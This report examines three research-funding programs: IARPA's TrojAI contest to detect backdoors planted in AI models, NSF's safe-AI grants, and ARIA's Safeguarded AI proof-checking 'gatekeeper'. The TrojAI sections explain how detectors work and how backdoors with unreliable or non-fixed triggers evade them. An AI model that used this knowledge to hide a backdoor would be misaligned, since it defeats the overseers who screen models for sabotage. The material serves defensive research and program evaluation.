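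To test trojan detectors, staff at NIST and their partners trained large batches of models and planted trojans in about half of them. They published some of the models, with labels, so the research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team sent in its detector as a software package, and NIST ran it on machines with no internet connection. The detector examined one secret model at a time and estimated the probability that it had a trojan. NIST had considered letting teams run the test themselves but decided against it, because researchers could then have studied suspicious models by hand.

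The testers had two secret test sets. Teams could attempt the main one about twice a day, so a patient team might have learned its contents by trial and error. The testers used the second set, called the holdout, to check for this.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public models and 100 in each secret set, all image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, simple video games, malware and finally large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In all, the testers built 19,264 models for 27 datasets. NIST posted results on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. Fewer entered than IARPA had hoped, but others used the data. Kristopher Reese, the later program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain had used the data to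 develop a kind of firewall for AI models.

Clean models can also misbehave. Some are badly trained, and others learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. The testers trained their models to be accurate and hard to fool so that detectors would mistake fewer ordinary errors for sabotage, but false alarms persisted throughout the program.

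### Changing the score

TrojAI first scored detectors using cross-entropy, also called the log score. If a model has a trojan and the detector gives it probability p, the score is −log(p). If the model is clean, the score is −log(1 − p). As with the Brier score, lower is better, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more harshly. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while a detector that gives a trojaned model a probability of zero gets an infinite log score. A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.693, and IARPA's target was half that, 0.347.

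Many early detectors could tell trojaned models from clean ones reasonably well but were bad at estimating probabilities. In the second round, one entry from Indiana University scored 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 50% every time, even though it was clearly better than chance at ranking models by how likely they were to be trojaned. Teams spent a good deal of time adjusting their probabilities. They also learned to clip them, never giving an answer close to 0 or 1, which improved their scores without detecting any more trojans.

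IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) the main measure. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. If a detector gives three trojaned models probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.5). Its ROC-AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

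This change was sensible for comparing research methods, but it made the score less informative for someone deciding whether a single model is trojaned. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.52 and every clean one 0.51 earns a perfect 1, but its user would still need to know that the cutoff belongs between those two numbers.

ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how rare trojans are. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, then among 1,000 models, half of them trojaned, it raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are correct. If only 2% are trojaned, it raises 116 alarms, of which 18 are correct. Its ROC-AUC is the same in both cases. The Army Research Office had anticipated this in its announcement, where three of the six example stages put trojans in only 2% of models, but over the program as a whole about half the models had them.

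### Two ways to find a trojan

The teams converged on two families of methods. One is weight analysis, which examines the numbers inside a model, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Planting a trojan changes some of these weights. A team computes statistics on the weights of many models known to be clean or trojaned, then trains a second program to tell the two groups apart. The method is fast and needs no input data. It works best on small models, because in a large one the attacker's changes can spread so thinly that they look like ordinary variation.

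Trigger inversion works backward from the misbehavior, searching for a small change to the input, such as a colored patch, that reliably pushes the model into the same wrong answer. If the search finds one, the model probably has a trojan. This method takes far more computing power, and it can fail when the trigger is large or resembles something natural. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models.

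The table compares ROC-AUC for one team's weight analysis with trigger inversion results from other teams.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Randomized navigation game, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

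These are good results for a field that barely existed in 2018, but they are uneven. On the network traffic round, either method would have scored the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one in more than a quarter of pairs.

### Perfect scores on language models

The program's most impressive results came in April 2024, in the first language-model round, when four teams' detectors reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0. One of them, a Purdue-led method called BAIT, looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. It started a sentence with each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary and checked whether the model then assigned unusually high probability to one fixed piece of text.

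The official secret set had only 12 models, because language models are expensive to train and test. Its rules also required every planted trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and models that fell short were set aside. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the program's testing partners, later reviewed 40 language models and chose 12 that performed well on ordinary tasks but had triggers below the 95% mark. They then ran each team's best detector on those 12. The four detectors that had previously been perfect gave very different results, and the worst did little better than guessing.

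An attacker might well accept a less reliable trojan. If a trigger works one time in five and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Such a trojan also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant, which makes it harder to notice.

The same researchers tried this on an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text. The official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked. Most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC, so unreliable trojans aren't always harder to find. The language-model experiment used only 12 models, so it would be unwise to put much weight on its perfect scores or on the size of the drop that followed.

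### What the program concluded

Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted, learning the peculiarities of one round's models and doing worse on others. The testers checked this by running detectors from three image rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's entry did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. A Purdue and Rutgers team did better, and its detectors carried over to more of the other rounds as the program went on. Detectors were also very sensitive to details of how the testers had trained the models, such as the number of passes through the data.

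In the entries the testers examined, scores on the main secret set were not much better than on the holdout, so teams had not overfit by learning the hidden answers through repeated attempts. Secrecy had protected the test against leaks, but it had not made the models in the test resemble those an attacker would build.

Removing a trojan was harder than finding one. The testers scored repairs with a measure they called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the repair eliminates by the share of ordinary performance that survives. If a trigger worked 95% of the time before the repair and 19% after, the repair eliminated 80% of the attack. If accuracy fell from 60% to 54%, the model kept 90% of its performance. Fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a late 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard for repairing language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues describe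 complete removal as an unsolved problem, because some of the trojan may remain and the user cannot be certain it is gone.

The final report lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the gaps in the research, although a few of the program's test models had up to nine billion. Leading commercial models are far bigger. The summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods "obsolete" against newer attacks, which is nearly the opposite of the impression the leaderboard alone would give.

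### Did the test replace the worry?

TrojAI was arguably an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The worry was that an enemy would get a sabotaged model past its users. The program tested whether software could distinguish models that NIST had sabotaged from models it hadn't, and several differences between the test and the real threat made the software's task easier. The plan was to tell teams at the start of each round what kinds of triggers to expect. The testers left out trojans that worked poorly. The program did not pay anyone to invent attacks that would evade the detectors, though testers could use published ones.

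BAIT, for example, searches for a fixed sentence, which is what the trojans in the language-model round made models produce. If a trojan instead made a model write insecure code, a little differently each time, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

Without a test, researchers would have had nothing to study, because nobody had a collection of real trojans. Somebody had to build one, and a built collection is always simpler than the real thing. Running the test also revealed its weaknesses. Program testers discovered the problem with unreliable triggers using models they had built for the official rounds, and false alarms on clean models led them to study natural trojans. A program that only funded good papers on AI security might have matched the more than 150 publications from TrojAI's teams without revealing that its best methods could fail. Some of the rules also made the test harder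 than real life, where a careful buyer can ask a vendor for training records or have an expert look at the model.

The reply is the better judgment of the program. The intelligence agencies learned from TrojAI that they can often screen small, specialized models if they have similar ones for comparison, but that they should not trust a clean result on a large language model. That bears on the original worry, so it counts as translation, even though the worry came from staff rather than Congress. The charge is harder to answer where the scores are concerned, because they are easy to misread. A ROC-AUC of 1.0 looks like a solved problem, but the conditions behind it take several chapters to explain, so a legislator or agency head who saw only the number could understandably stop worrying too soon.

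The threat also changed faster than TrojAI's tests. Meta released the first version of LLaMA, a language model that outside researchers could examine, in February 2023, and TrojAI's first language-model round came 14 months later. The research teams finished in 2024, as trojans in AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, were becoming a serious research topic. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seems to be "ending too soon", though other DARPA and IARPA programs plan to continue the work.

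### Choosing a score and noticing when it fails

A program manager who sets a score makes several choices at once, and not all of them look important at the time.

| Choice | ACE | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a good score | Probabilities close to what happened | At first, accurate probabilities; later, correct ranking |
| Where the cases come from | Agencies wrote questions and events answered them | Testers built the models |
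| How often the bad case occurs | As often as in the real world | In about half of the models |
| What stays secret | Nothing, because nobody knew the future | Two sets of test models |
| What counts as doing nothing | The plain average of a crowd | Random guessing |
| Target | 20% better in year one, 50% in year four | Halfway from guessing to perfect |
| What the score leaves out | How much a question matters, and whether analysts use the answer | Unreliable triggers, training records, human inspection |

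How well a test matches the original worry probably depends most on where its cases come from. ACE, the forecasting program, used events that IARPA did not control, such as whether a president left office, so its test had to stay fairly close to real-world problems. In TrojAI, the hidden-backdoor program, the testers controlled everything about their models, so each rule they adopted to keep the test tidy also reduced how much of the worry it covered.

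Some signs that a score no longer serves its purpose appear while a program is still running. Teams may gain points without learning anything about the problem, as they did by clipping probabilities. Someone may beat the final target in the first year, as in ACE, which suggests that the target was too low or that a harder question should replace it. Intended users may also ignore the results.

Scores may also gather just past the target. In nine TrojAI rounds between June 2020 and January 2022, the Purdue group's trigger inversion results had cross-entropies between 0.26 and 0.34, all slightly better than the announced target of 0.347. The team may have been doing just enough to pass, since the testers noticed that teams tended to turn to more experimental methods once they had beaten a round. Clipping the detector's probabilities could also produce this pattern by itself, because a detector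 that is right 90% of the time and always answers either 10% or 90% will score about 0.33. A manager who sees such a cluster should ask the team about it before drawing conclusions.

The most useful check is to run the best methods on the cases that the rules excluded. By the end of TrojAI, the testers had more than 28,000 leftover models, some spare and others rejected for failing the entry requirements. If the testers had scored a few dozen of the rejected models in every round and posted the result next to the official score, the weakness in the language-model detectors might have shown up while the teams still had time and money to work on it.

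## Choosing whom to fund: safe-AI grants at the National Science Foundation

IARPA could build its own tests and drop teams that did badly on them. NSF mostly makes grants, which leave researchers fairly free once they have the money, so its staff steer research mainly at the start, by writing the solicitation and choosing among proposals. Most applicants have worked on one subject for years and would like to continue, so a solicitation partly filters research people already wanted to do.

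### RANN, 1971 to 1977

NSF's largest early attempt to aim university science at public problems was the Research Applied to National Needs (RANN) program. In 1968 Congress had amended NSF's founding law to let the agency support applied research. The Nixon administration then wanted science to help with domestic problems such as pollution, and its budget office pressed NSF to do more useful work. RANN spent a little under half a billion dollars on subjects including solar energy, earthquake engineering, fire safety and city services. Its staff chose the topics and supervised grantees more closely than was usual at NSF.

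The results varied. Earthquake engineers already had their own field and many open questions, and NSF kept funding them after RANN ended, under a national earthquake program that Congress set up in 1977. The social research did worse. In 1976 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, judged it uneven and on average undistinguished. Many scientists also feared that applied work would take money from basic research. RANN had already lost most of its energy projects to a new federal energy agency in 1975, and in 1977 NSF dissolved the program and moved what remained elsewhere in NSF.

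### A donor and two workshops

NSF published the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on February 27, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a car that recognizes pedestrians. Part of the push came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave NSF $5 million, a quarter of the program's planned total, as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, was also a partner. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the NSF solicitation, names both donors but no request from Congress when it describes the program's purpose.

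The donors had little control over who got the money. NSF made the award decisions itself and barred the donors' employees from joining any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. It did let the donors observe the review, read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and receive the grantees' reports.

NSF staff were interested in the subject before the solicitation. In September 2022 the agency held an online workshop on safety and trust in AI, "particularly through formal methods/verification and theory lenses", according to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022). Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification. CPS-VO is a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as robots, cars and power grids. Pavithra Prabhakar, an NSF program officer, presented the workshop's goals, and five months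 later the solicitation listed her as one of four officers to contact. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, one of the workshop's co-chairs, develops software to verify cyber-physical systems, according to CPS-VO's *Program Co-Chairs*.

NSF also sponsored a workshop closer to the donor's worry, on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. It included a talk by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF planned to use the results in deciding whether to start a separate program of up to $40 million over three years.

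The donor's money therefore probably enlarged or sped up something NSF staff already had in mind, although the public record does not show who approached whom.

### What the solicitation asked for

NSF planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between fiscal 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. Five foundation grants and four synergy grants, all at the maximum, would have used exactly one year's $10 million.

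Every proposal had to explain which parts of the system used machine learning, define safety for the whole system in plain English, and state the conditions under which the definition would hold. It also had to propose a way to check that the system was safe and a plan for testing that method. For a delivery robot, a team might promise only that the robot would never come within half a meter of a person in daylight on dry pavement, then test that promise in simulation and on a small prototype. NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of the four required sections on these points, or if it was for a synergy project and included no experiment on an actual system.

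NSF also excluded four kinds of work:

- applying existing machine-learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness or uncertainty;
- studying learning-enabled systems without studying their safety at the same time;
- making systems safer mainly by making them more accurate;
- defending systems against deliberate attack.

The ban on accuracy research was sensible because almost any machine-learning project makes a system more accurate, and researchers could describe that as safety. NSF probably excluded research on attacks because it already had a security program, but this also ruled out work that many people would call AI safety, such as stopping users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice.

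The text mixes the vocabularies of two research communities. "Safety specifications" and "environmental assumptions" come from formal methods and control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable. Researchers who worry about advanced AI would recognize other phrases, such as "competently achieving unintended objectives", which appears on a list of undesirable behaviors and means skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. NSF also mentioned reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss. But the control theorists' terms appear in the compulsory sections and the review criteria, whereas the other phrases appear only in the introductory text, and reverse-engineering is qualified by "in some instances". An applicant who studied robots could easily fill in the required sections, while one who studied chatbots would first have had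 to work out what an "end-to-end" guarantee for a conversation might be.

The timetable gave established groups another advantage. The first deadline, May 26, 2023, came 88 days after publication, which left newcomers little time to form a team and write 15 pages on an unfamiliar subject. They had almost eleven months to prepare for the second deadline, January 16, 2024.

### The first eleven awards

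In late 2023, NSF announced 11 awards totaling $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned for the year. The table sorts them by main problem, based on the agency's one-paragraph summaries. Several projects involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good results.

| Main problem | Awards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Control and robotics | 4 | Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State); robots that learn under precise safety rules (Penn); autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles (Illinois and South Carolina); balancing safety against the need to gather data in new surroundings (Penn and Berkeley) |
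| Robustness | 2 | Power systems during rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley); rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving cars fail (Virginia) |
| Monitoring | 2 | Detecting data unlike anything in training (Wisconsin); a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes (Princeton) |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT (Harvard); verifying and enforcing limits on what AI generates (UCLA and Illinois) |
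| Other | 1 | Measuring and verifying the safety of autonomous systems (Nebraska and Augusta) |

Some projects could go in more than one row. Princeton's supervisor, for example, is also a robotics project. However one sorts them, about seven of the eleven are mainly about robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world, and only two are mainly about generative AI.

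Judging by their summaries, all eleven grants fit the solicitation, but together they cover a much narrower range of topics than it did. NSF had listed medicine, criminal justice and finance among the relevant uses, but none of the summaries is about any of these, and none mentions reverse-engineering a model.

The recipients' backgrounds fit this pattern. Most came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for grantees that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania. Few people from other fields may have applied, or reviewers from these three fields may have preferred proposals in a style they knew. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart. A count of applications by subject from the agency would have helped.

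### Continuing old work and relabelling it

Several teams continued earlier research. Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, had helped develop a well-known method for detecting unfamiliar data by 2018. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a slide deck for the 2025 workshop, gives the example of a driving model that is 95% sure an unknown object is a billboard and therefore safe to drive past. The slides then move to newer systems, language models that also process images. Detecting unfamiliar data was an old subject for Li, but it was exactly what NSF had asked for.

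The researchers at Penn and Berkeley wanted to identify "safety-rich data", the small part of a robot's experience from which it learns most about danger, according to Penn's GRASP Lab. This was a fairly new question in an established field. A four-legged robot spends most of its time walking on flat ground, and more data from flat ground would not help much with a steep or slippery slope.

The Illinois project relied on old connections. Taylor Tucker, writing for the university, reports that the South Carolina partner was a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory of the project's leader, Naira Hovakimyan. Their planned "Data-enabled Simplex" is named after a 1990s design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one malfunctions. Such ties are not improper, and people who have worked together before can start quickly.

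The other Penn project comes closer to the kind NSF had ruled out, which did not deal with safety from the start. In his workshop talk, *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*, Jayaraman (2025) presented a method for teaching robots long sequences of steps. He listed safety constraints, safety interventions and stress testing as future work "towards NSF SafeAI". But the talk lasted five minutes and covered one paper from a larger project, and a precise way to tell a robot what to do may well be a first step toward telling it what to avoid.

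Comparing a proposal's planned experiments with the team's last few papers is a better way to spot relabelling than reading the proposal's wording. Honest applicants also echo the solicitation, because reviewers score them on how well they answer it. One award's abstract, as listed by CPS-VO, begins, "Learning-enabled systems have been rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities", and the solicitation opens with almost the same phrase. NSF also told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the program's initials. A team has relabelled its work if it has added only a paragraph about safety and would run the same experiments without it. By that standard, Li's project looks like a good match for the call, while Jayaraman's talk doesn't settle whether the work was relabelled.

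The program addressed worries about self-driving cars well, but its response to the donor's worry about advanced AI was much weaker. There is a decent case that research on robot safety helps with both. NSF asked for general methods that would work beyond a single problem, and a reliable warning that a model has received unfamiliar input would be valuable in a chatbot as well as a car. But *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. A minimum distance from a pedestrian is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive its user".

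### The second round

NSF made more awards after the January 2024 deadline. CPS-VO lists one that ends in September 2027, to a Purdue researcher who studies programming tools and software safety. Another went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech, whose specialties, according to CPS-VO, include reinforcement learning and control theory. These awards suggest that the second round was fairly similar to the first, though two are too few to be sure.

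The program has no later deadline, and NSF now marks it as archived. It seems to have ended on schedule, since the solicitation covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024. The organizers of the February 2025 workshop invited specialists in language and machine-learning theory to bring in other views of safety. One of the four discussion groups dealt with attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject the original call had excluded. *Science of Safe AI* argues for a broader, government-funded research program on the grounds that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to profit from. The workshop's participants had an obvious interest in such a program, but the argument about companies is a standard reason for public funding and does not depend on who makes it.

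### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

NSF might have attracted a wider range of people by offering larger grants. The best evidence on how large they would have to be comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) studied targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists could ignore these calls and submit their own projects to NIH's open competitions, so Myers could infer from their decisions how much money it takes to get them to change subject.

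Myers first measured how far each call was from each scientist's usual work, using a National Library of Medicine algorithm that compares the topics in two documents and gives more weight to rare shared topics. He then examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. In a typical pairing, the scientist had roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying. Myers estimated how much that chance rose when the call was closer to the scientist's past work and when it offered more money. He also allowed for competition, because a call that offers more money attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing. Dividing the effect of distance by the effect of money gives the extra money needed to offset a given increase in distance.

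Getting a scientist to change subject by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year, according to the working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a fairly small change. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

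According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% of scientists by closeness to a call mattered roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. In practice, NIH paid far less than a fourfold premium. In one appendix comparison, its targeted grants were only about 8% larger than its open ones, so the calls must have drawn mostly scientists already close to the subject.

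NSF's first 11 safe-AI awards averaged just under $1 million each over three or four years, or at most about $330,000 a year for a whole team. If computer scientists were as reluctant to change research topics as medical researchers, that would have been far too little money to attract many people from other fields.

AI researchers may be easier to draw to new subjects than medical scientists. A medical scientist may need new equipment that costs over $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can often switch subjects with the same computers. AI researchers have also changed subjects quickly when a new kind of model appeared. Myers observed who applied for funding, which may differ from what they went on to study, and NIH did not choose its topics at random. Its staff told him that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps, probably in subjects that scientists already liked less. The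 fourfold figure is therefore better read as a sign that money has a weak effect on what researchers choose to study than as an estimate to use in a budget.

Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue targeted grants.

### When managers overrule reviewers

Program managers also shape research by choosing among proposals. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a DARPA-style agency in the US Department of Energy, offers a rare chance to compare managers' choices with reviewers'. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that the law gives the agency's program directors renewable three-year terms and discretion over which projects to recommend. The agency also collects outside reviews of every full proposal, so researchers can work out which projects would have been funded on scores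 alone.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained the scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. They set a hypothetical cutoff for each program. In one battery program, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so the cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. Goldstein and Kearney called a funded project "promoted" if its average score was below its program's cutoff.

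Among 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million, 55% were promoted, compared with around 69% if directors had picked at random. Directors therefore paid some attention to the scores but departed from them more often than not. Each extra point of average score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection.

Directors also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Suppose one proposal scores 3, 3 and 3, and another scores 5, 3 and 1. Both average 3, but ARPA-E was more likely to fund the second, because one reviewer rated it highly. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the overall effect of disagreement became too weak to be sure of, but the preference for a high top score remained. Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when average scores were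 equal.

The promoted projects did about as well as the rest in producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. But projects with a low minimum score were about 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a single harsh reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real weakness.

The study is good evidence that managers use their discretion and that the early results weren't disastrous, but it can't establish that they choose better than a panel. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, and those might have done better than anything ARPA-E funded. The sample is also small, and the results are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely. A few years is too short a time to judge energy technology. Kearney also invests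 for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

ARPA-E also had the advantage that its directors could set numerical targets, such as a battery's cost per unit of energy, which even an eccentric project had to aim for. An AI safety program lacks such targets, so its managers have more room to fund friends or favorite theories.

### Panel or manager, broad or narrow, old hands or newcomers

Reviewers usually see only a few proposals each, so unlike a manager, they can't tell whether a program as a whole covers the problem. Several ARPA-E directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they deliberately backed different technical approaches to the same target. NSF's rules allowed something similar, because the program officer considers the reviewers' advice but writes the recommendation. An officer who noticed that robotics projects were filling the list could have passed over one of them for a slightly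 lower-scoring proposal on the inner workings of language models, if anyone had submitted one. For a program like this, it is probably best for reviewers to screen out unsound work and for a manager to choose among the rest. The manager should give a written reason for every departure from the ranking, to discourage favoritism and to let someone check later whether those choices worked out.

A broad call attracts more proposals but gives staff less control over which part of the problem they fund. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus. Myers recounts that NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. The breadth of the call may have been good preparation for the next epidemic, but it did not guarantee that any of the money would go to Zika.

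NSF's safe-AI call covered many kinds of systems but accepted only a narrow range of evidence, and the evidence requirement seems to have had more influence on who won. The agency could have kept the broad call and reserved, say, $3 million of each round for language models, with a looser definition of acceptable evidence. If too few good proposals arrived, staff might feel obliged to fund weak ones, but the agency could avoid this by returning unspent money to the general pool.

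Established researchers are the better choice when their field already studies the problem, because they can start at once and know which ideas have failed. If the field's usual questions don't address the worry, newcomers are worth paying for, but Myers's results suggest that bigger grants are an expensive way to recruit them. Cheaper methods include longer notice, small planning grants, and money for graduate students who have not yet settled on a subject. Nobody seems to have measured how well these work, so an agency that tries them should keep track of who applies. Staff can also invite people from neighboring fields to help write the call. NSF's grantees held a workshop with language-model researchers, but not until 13 months after the last deadline.

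## Changing course in mid-program: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Programme Directors at ARIA have far more freedom than NSF's staff to change what they fund after a program has started. In late 2025 ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program, around the time applications for that part closed. Six months later it published a new description of the program's purpose. It is unclear whether ARIA had found a better route to the same goal or had moved the money to a different problem. Parliament had never named a problem for ARIA to work on, so its instructions don't resolve the question.

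### What Parliament asked for

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to carry out or fund research in any science or technology, and does not mention AI. ARIA must consider how its work could benefit the UK through economic growth, invention or a better quality of life, but almost any useful research would meet that condition.

Some MPs had wanted the planned agency to have a more specific remit. In February 2021 the House of Commons science committee called it "a brand in search of a product" and suggested that it serve a clear client, probably a government department, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder* (2021). The science minister, Amanda Solloway, refused a month later, saying that a limited remit would tip the balance toward "short-term political priorities", according to Research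 Professional News' *Advanced Research and Invention Agency will meet UK’s ‘obligation’*.

In June 2021 MPs voted on an amendment to give ARIA a "core mission". It would have required ARIA to consider the country's net zero climate target for ten years, after which ministers would have set new missions every five years with Parliament's approval (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The government replied that "continued chopping and changing" would make it harder for ARIA to commit to long-term programs (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, 2021). MPs rejected the amendment by 363 votes to 262 (TheyWorkForYou, 2021). They also rejected a proposal to put ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act, by 363 to 264.

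The Act also limits what ministers can do afterwards. They can give ARIA orders only on grounds of national security, for example to end a research partnership. They cannot dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and then only if both Houses agree. They still appoint the chair and most of the other outside board members, and they can attach conditions to the grants they give ARIA and demand information from it.

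ARIA must have its accounts audited every year and produce an annual report for Parliament. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between ARIA and the science department (DSIT), also requires it to publish who receives its program money, except where national security is at stake. But ARIA evaluates its own programs, and the first formal review of its performance comes only after ten years, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

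Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) predict that ARIA will achieve "only a small fraction" of its ambitious goals. This tolerance of failure protects a director whose research fails and removes one motive for changing the subject of the research to hide the failure.

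The UK government expected programs to change as they went along. Its policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), said that program managers could "shift project objectives and milestones" and stop projects quickly. One example is an engineer with £20 million to develop a flying personal transport device, who starts and stops projects as evidence comes in. But each program would also have a "clearly defined" mission, so the engineer could presumably swap one fuel for another but not give up on flight.

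### The gatekeeper

The worry about AI came from the Programme Director, David Dalrymple, without any instruction from Parliament. Dalrymple was a software engineer who had helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to The Next Web (2024), his extensive earlier research on AI safety led him to the program's central idea.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) cited a warning from AI researchers and company heads about the risk of human extinction. He argued that the usual safety checks could not rule out such dangers. Developers put a finite list of questions to a model and release it if unsafe answers are rare enough, or they ask skilled testers to provoke bad behavior. These methods can reveal problems but cannot show that there are none, because users will try things the testers did not.

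He wanted a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit for every starting condition in a defined range, even if the range contains infinitely many. Suppose an AI system will balance supply and demand on a power grid. Testers might try it on 1,000 past days, but a proof could cover every day on which demand stays between, say, 20 and 50 gigawatts, including days unlike any in the records.

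Dalrymple called his method a gatekeeper. For the grid, it would work like this:

1. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, with equations for its power stations, lines and demand. Human experts review every change to the model.
2. They write a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes and how unlikely they must be.
3. An AI system proposes a controller, the software that will run the grid, and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
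4. A small, simple program checks the proof. The controller goes to work only if the proof is valid.

The same parts appear in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. People therefore need to trust only the short program that checks the proof, not the AI that finds it.

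The specification is harder than it looks. One of Dalrymple's examples amounts to this:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Under this rule, a controller that saves ten people and injures one bystander has caused harm. Someone else might prefer to count the total number of people hurt. Mathematics can't settle which rule is right, so the program also paid for social research on how the people affected could decide what risks to accept.

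A proof also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the equations leave out a way that transformers fail, a controller could pass the check and still cause a blackout. Dalrymple planned to reduce this risk with monitors that compare incoming data with the model. He also wanted a backup controller that could take over, much like the Simplex design in one of NSF's grants.

### Three areas and a political aim

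Dalrymple divided the program into three technical areas, each aimed at a different objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | Languages, databases and interfaces for models, specifications and proofs |
| Machine learning | AI with provable safety could not compete with ordinary AI | AI that helps write models, find proofs and train controllers that a checker can verify |
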